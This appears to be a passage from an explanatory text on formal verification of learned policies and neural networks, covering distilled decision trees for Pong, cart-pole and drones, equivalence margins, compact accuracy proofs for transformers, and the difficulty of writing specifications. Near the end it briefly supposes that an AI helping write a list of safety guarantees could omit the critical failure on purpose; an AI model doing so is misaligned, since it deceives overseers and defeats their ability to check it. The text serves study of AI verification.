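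Bastani and colleagues checked a distilled decision tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The specification was that the paddle never misses the ball. It is enough to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen is always moving up again within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next fall. The tree had 31 nodes and had played 50 perfect test games, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding a node to the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

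The original network did not fail on that counterexample, so distillation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the network failed on others.

In a second task, cart-pole, the fault came from the original network. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its upright resting position after a small disturbance. The network and its tree both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Making the tree more faithful to the network would not have helped, so they distilled a new tree from a conventional controller designed for stability. They proved that this tree was stable near the resting position for a close approximation of the physics.

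### Failures after the tenth step

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a three-node cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step task. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended such proofs to many more steps. Its verifier starts with a box that contains every possible starting state and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree outputs a single action for each piece. For each piece, it calculates a new box guaranteed to contain every state that could come next, and repeats the process. If no box leaves the safe region, the policy is safe for the number of steps checked. The boxes are slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

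König and colleagues trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and picked three with nearly perfect scores, along with three tree policies that had learned without a source network. All six passed the ten-step check. None passed for 200 steps, and the proof for one of them ended after 27. They also found starting states from which two of the VIPER trees break the safety rule, so those two definitely fail. For one tree, a sample of 100 million starting states contained only 12 such states. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including any.

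König and colleagues then used the verifier's counterexamples to repair trees. They traced each violation back to earlier states and started half of the practice episodes there. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, none of the 12 original policies was safe from every starting position. After at most five rounds of repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the extra practice used ordinary starting states. On cart-pole, repair raised the average proof length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. In most cart-pole runs, the verifier ran out of memory before reaching 200 steps.

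The repaired trees had learned directly from practice, so they had no source network to match. If developers repaired a distilled tree this way, each round would probably add disagreements with the source network, which they would have to record as intended exceptions.

A proof also doesn't make a tree readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for producing trees with too many nodes for people to work through the decisions themselves. The criticism is fair for a tree with 769 nodes, although people can still read the few branches that lead to a dangerous action.

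### Carrying a property back to the source

If the source network stays in service, a proof about the distilled model is useful only if the property carries over. It does when the distilled model satisfies the property with room to spare. Suppose an output must never exceed a limit L, the distilled model g stays at least m below the limit, and g is ε-equivalent to the source f with ε < m. Then for every x in the declared domain,

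f(x) < g(x) + ε ≤ L − m + ε < L

For example, a specification might limit doses to 10 mg. A solver proves that the program never recommends more than 9.4 mg, which leaves a margin m of 0.6 mg. If a second proof shows that the network's dose always differs from the program's by less than 0.5 mg, the network always stays below 9.9 mg. If the tolerance ε were 0.8 mg, the network could reach almost 10.2 mg, so the proofs wouldn't establish whether it obeys the limit. If the program instead recommended 10.5 mg for some patient and ε were 0.5 mg, the network would also exceed the limit for that patient.

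The conclusion is proved only for inputs that both proofs cover. If the first covers patients from 50 to 120 kg and the second covers those from 60 to 100 kg, the conclusion is proved only for patients from 60 to 100 kg. An average difference can't replace ε. A rule about which answer has the highest logit needs a margin of at least 2ε.

In language models, ε may be too large for any realistic margin. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the difference between parts of GPT-2 and the more interpretable networks that researchers substitute for them. The bound grew in later layers, but so did the differences they found by direct attack, so the growth was not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

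Control over many steps is harder still, because one different action can lead to states that the distilled model would never have reached. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, faced this problem with simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a grid. They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 decision nodes, which chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process, to check 18 properties of a five-drone team. The trees satisfied 16, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision during a 200-step episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

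If a tree and its network disagree on a share δ of actions, Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound for an episode of H steps is

P(collision with networks) ≤ P(collision with trees) + H · δ

With H = 200 and δ = 0.021, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 4.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. It would fall below 1% only if the tree disagreed on at most about one action in 29,000. Testing about 86,000 independent states without finding a disagreement would support that rate at 95% confidence, but these trees disagree far more often.

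Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between networks and trees. They plausibly attribute this encouraging agreement to the fact that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. But the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which could have been run without the trees. Even the trees' figures are not strict guarantees, because the PRISM model includes estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

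### Compact proofs

A compact proof avoids the separate equivalence step by using an interpretation of the network to prove something about the network itself. Gross and colleagues write a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and prove that

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every network M of the given design

Running C on a particular network gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. Researchers use the interpretation to design C, but the proof doesn't assume the interpretation is correct. If the interpretation is wrong, C returns a lower minimum, which is still valid.

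The last section gave their results for transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The same proofs also work for longer lists, where running every input is out of the question. These are averages over 151 networks for each length, and the accuracies for lists of five or more are estimates from samples:

| Length of list | Accuracy | Operations to run every input | Accuracy guaranteed by longer proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed by shorter proof | Operations |
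|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2⁵⁴ | 94.1% | 2²⁶ | 70.5% | 2²² |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2⁸⁶ | 91.4% | 2²⁸ | 67.4% | 2²³ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 88.4% | 2²⁹ | 56.1% | 2²⁴ |

As before, the longer proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers. This is enough because the attention head averages all the numbers' contributions, so a list with many different numbers can't be worse for the network than the worst of these simpler lists. The number of cases scales with 64³ (about 262,000), while there are 64²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible lists of twenty numbers.

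The proof certifies particular lists, so a developer can identify the ones it does not certify. For lists of four, these are about 790,000 of the 16.8 million. Running the network on just those would give its exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the computation needed to run it on every list. For lists of twenty, far too many uncertified lists remain to run them all.

Better understanding can also tighten a guarantee at no extra cost. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(y) + g(y, z), where

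f(y) = 10y

g(y, z) = −10y + z

with y equal to 0 or 1 and z equal to −1 or 1. The sum is just z, so the true minimum is −1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 for f and −11 for g, a total of −11, because it uses y = 0 in one part and y = 1 in the other. Somebody who knows that g depends mostly on y can move its average over z, which is −10y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the second is z, which gives the correct minimum. For lists of four, this technique raised the shorter proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

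Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined a compact proof with the margin argument. Their networks take two permutations of five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. From each trained network, Wu and colleagues built an idealised copy that follows their explanation exactly. Because the copy is symmetric, its correct logit exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair, so a single run is enough to measure that margin. They then bounded how far the original network's logits could be from the copy's. For every pair where this difference was too small to overcome the margin, the original network had to be correct.

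Of 100 networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95%, while about half received 0%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not follow the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations with compact proofs, and these results support doing so when the grade is good. A poor grade is harder to interpret, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of turning the earlier explanation into a proof may have produced needlessly low guarantees.

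### How small errors add up

A proof that assumes the worst case for each unexplained part of a network can greatly overestimate their combined effect. Suppose 100 such parts can each change a logit by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case all the changes are in the same direction and add up to 1. A network whose correct answer leads by 0.5 would then almost always be right, but the proof would fail.

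Gross and colleagues found that a very simple pattern describes the whole table of attention scores with little error. The table is the product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial. Multiplying the matrices first avoids this problem but makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

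Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, measured how much looser a proven error bound is when a mechanism is only partly understood. Their network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They showed that part of it approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. The actual error was 3 to 5%, but they could only prove upper bounds of 48 to 70%. The errors from rectangles that cover too much area partly cancel those from neighbouring rectangles that cover too little, and Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate that effect efficiently.

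Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a model that describes the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. If eₗ is the error bound after layer l, then

eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error from that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. With current crosscoders, the bounds are meaningful for single layers but not for a whole language model. Proofs at that scale need to be automated because writing them by hand for each network is impractical, but automation won't help until the errors become much smaller.

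### Writing the specification

All these methods need a precise property, and many of the properties people care about are hard to state formally. The largest number in a list and two drones in the same cell are easy to define, but for cooperation, Farooq and Iqbal had to use substitutes. One was that drones take on different roles, which they defined as one drone being more than twice as far from its target as another. Drones could meet that condition by chance, without dividing the work between them.

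Properties of language are harder to specify. Ladner and Althoff wanted sentences with the same meaning to produce similar results, so they needed a definition of "same meaning". Their mildest version replaces one word with a synonym from a dictionary database. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of these replacements. Some of those changes are surely faults, but others may be correct, because two synonyms often lead to different next words. A model can therefore violate the formal property without violating the intended one. The earlier example, not deceiving the user, is even harder to define.

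A proof about an agent also depends on a model of its surroundings. Bastani and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that engineers already have such models for most real robots. König and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are not enough for safety-critical agents, although they accept that their own proofs hold only for known dynamics and a limited number of steps. This argument is good when applied to controllers with a few measured inputs, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, whose surroundings include the people it talks to.

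Supporters of proof can also reply that an incomplete specification can still be useful. A proof that two drones never collide rules out one serious failure, even if nobody can define good teamwork. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people would have to judge only the specification, which is much shorter than the system itself. But a long list of narrow guarantees can still omit the failure that matters, and an AI that helps write the list could leave it out by mistake or on purpose.

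Before relying on a specification, developers can test it by writing deliberately bad programs, such as a controller that never turns the heater on, and checking whether the specification rejects them. They can also use a solver to find unusual behaviour that the specification allows, then have people judge it. These tests find only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for or that the solver's examples happen to reveal.
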